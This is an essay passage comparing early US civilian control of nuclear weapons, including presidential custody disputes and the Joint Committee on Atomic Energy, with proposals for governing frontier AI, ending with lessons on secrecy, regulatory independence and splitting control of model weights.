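Whether control stayed civilian depends on whether control means custody of the weapons or authority over their use. The military got nearly all the bombs within 13 years, but elected presidents kept formal authority to use them. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* attributes the loss of civilian custody to sealed weapons and the perceived need to react fast. In *Guarding the guardians*, the political scientist Peter Feaver looks for a more general pattern and models how command over nuclear weapons changes over time. If there is such a pattern, a less suspicious president than Truman might have given up custody sooner, but a more suspicious one would still have faced pressure to give it up later.

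Historians also disagree about how deliberately Truman kept control. Wellerstein portrays Truman as hating the bomb and acting on that feeling. The Cipher Brief's *The Burden of the Bomb* faults Wellerstein for leaving out Warner Schilling's classic article on the hydrogen bomb decision, subtitled "How to Decide without Actually Choosing". Schilling portrays Truman as putting off hard choices by taking the smallest step available. Wellerstein's account fits the 1948 refusal better, but Schilling's may help explain the transfers after 1950, when Truman first released the bombs without their cores and later released only a few cores.

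The commission was most accountable to the Joint Committee. By 1957, defence officials were showing the committee where the stockpile was, and generals were explaining how many weapons they wanted, which for the army was 151,000. In 1960 the committee's members argued with the administration over nuclear weapons on allied aircraft. Representative Chet Holifield accepted that an American guard could keep custody of a bomb while the plane was on the ground, but denied that the president could let an allied pilot take off with it before hostilities began. Members then toured bases in Europe and found some bombs poorly protected. Their report helped to persuade President Kennedy to order coded locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962.

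Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is probably the best evidence that a well-informed committee can improve control of a secret technology. It had its own expert advisers, and its members went to see the weapons instead of relying on briefings. But being well informed did not make it cautious. Brien McMahon used his position as chairman to press for more bombs. *Government of the Atom* (1963), by the lawyer Harold Green and the political scientist Alan Rosenthal, describes a committee so powerful that it shared in executive decisions, which makes it harder to regard as an outside check. The public learned little from the committee's arguments because most of them took place in secret.

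The Act did not prevent power from concentrating in one office. The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the bomb helped create a presidency with much greater secret and unilateral authority. One could reply, as Truman believed, that a single elected decision-maker was safer than several generals. But there was a third option in 1948, because Congress could have required the consent of another official. It did not do so in 1946 or later.

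### What carries over to AI

The Atomic Energy Commission is a more relevant precedent for power concentration than the Manhattan Project or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because only the Commission governed who commanded the technology at home. People who cite the atomic precedent often mean the other two. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to win a race to build AI as capable as people. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence might eventually need something like the IAEA, which inspects countries' nuclear sites, and Belfield's proposal for certifying national AI regimes follows a similar model.

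Others think the nuclear comparison leads to bad policy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that an American AI Manhattan Project would provoke rivals to sabotage it or retaliate. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few holders. They argue that such restrictions are hard to enforce and concentrate power.

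Four differences weaken the comparison with the commission in particular.

| | Atomic energy in 1946 | Frontier AI in 2026 | Consequence for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The government had paid for nearly everything | Private companies own the models | A state monopoly would mean taking businesses from their owners and paying for them |
| Copying | A bomb could be in only one place | Anyone with a model's weights can copy them | Handing over a model does not prove that the holder has kept no copy |
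| Scarce material | Uranium, and huge plants to process it | Perhaps advanced chips | Limiting chips controls less as training becomes more efficient |
| Everyday use | Very little outside research | Millions of people and businesses use it | Locking models away would deprive the public of something it already relies on |

The most promising comparison is between chips and uranium. A government can count chips and inspect data centres, much as the Atomic Energy Commission kept track of uranium. But chips have many harmless uses, and their presence in a data centre does not show who is using a model or for what. Tracking chips would therefore help inspectors find a large project more than it would help them judge it.

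Making secrecy the default would work badly for AI. According to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 2024 account of private meetings, Biden administration officials raised the possibility of classifying the mathematics behind AI, as earlier governments had classified areas of physics. Atomic secrecy didn't prevent the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in August 1949, but it hid the plutonium injections for decades. Companies and agencies already keep secret much of what their best models do. A law could let them protect weights and dangerous technical details while forbidding them to classify evidence of illegal or unauthorised use.

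The conflict between promoting a technology and regulating it applies more directly to AI. Emil Michael helps buy AI for the Pentagon and wants the military to adopt it quickly, but he is also responsible on the Super Intelligence Force for how companies report incidents. Congress could give incident reports to a body that neither buys nor promotes AI, as it separated nuclear regulation from nuclear research in 1974. It would also have to fund that body's technical staff, or its inspectors could come to depend on the companies as much as the commission's 11 civilians depended on the soldiers around them.

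The custody dispute also suggests how a division of control over AI might fail. Each transfer of bombs had a plausible military reason, and the president could approve it without a vote in Congress. If a statute split the keys to a model's weights among several parties but let the president reassign them in the national interest, one agency could gain enough keys over a series of emergencies to act alone. Congress could require its approval for any permanent reassignment and make emergency transfers expire automatically. Engineers would also have to keep the keys separate in later versions of the system, even when combining them would save time.
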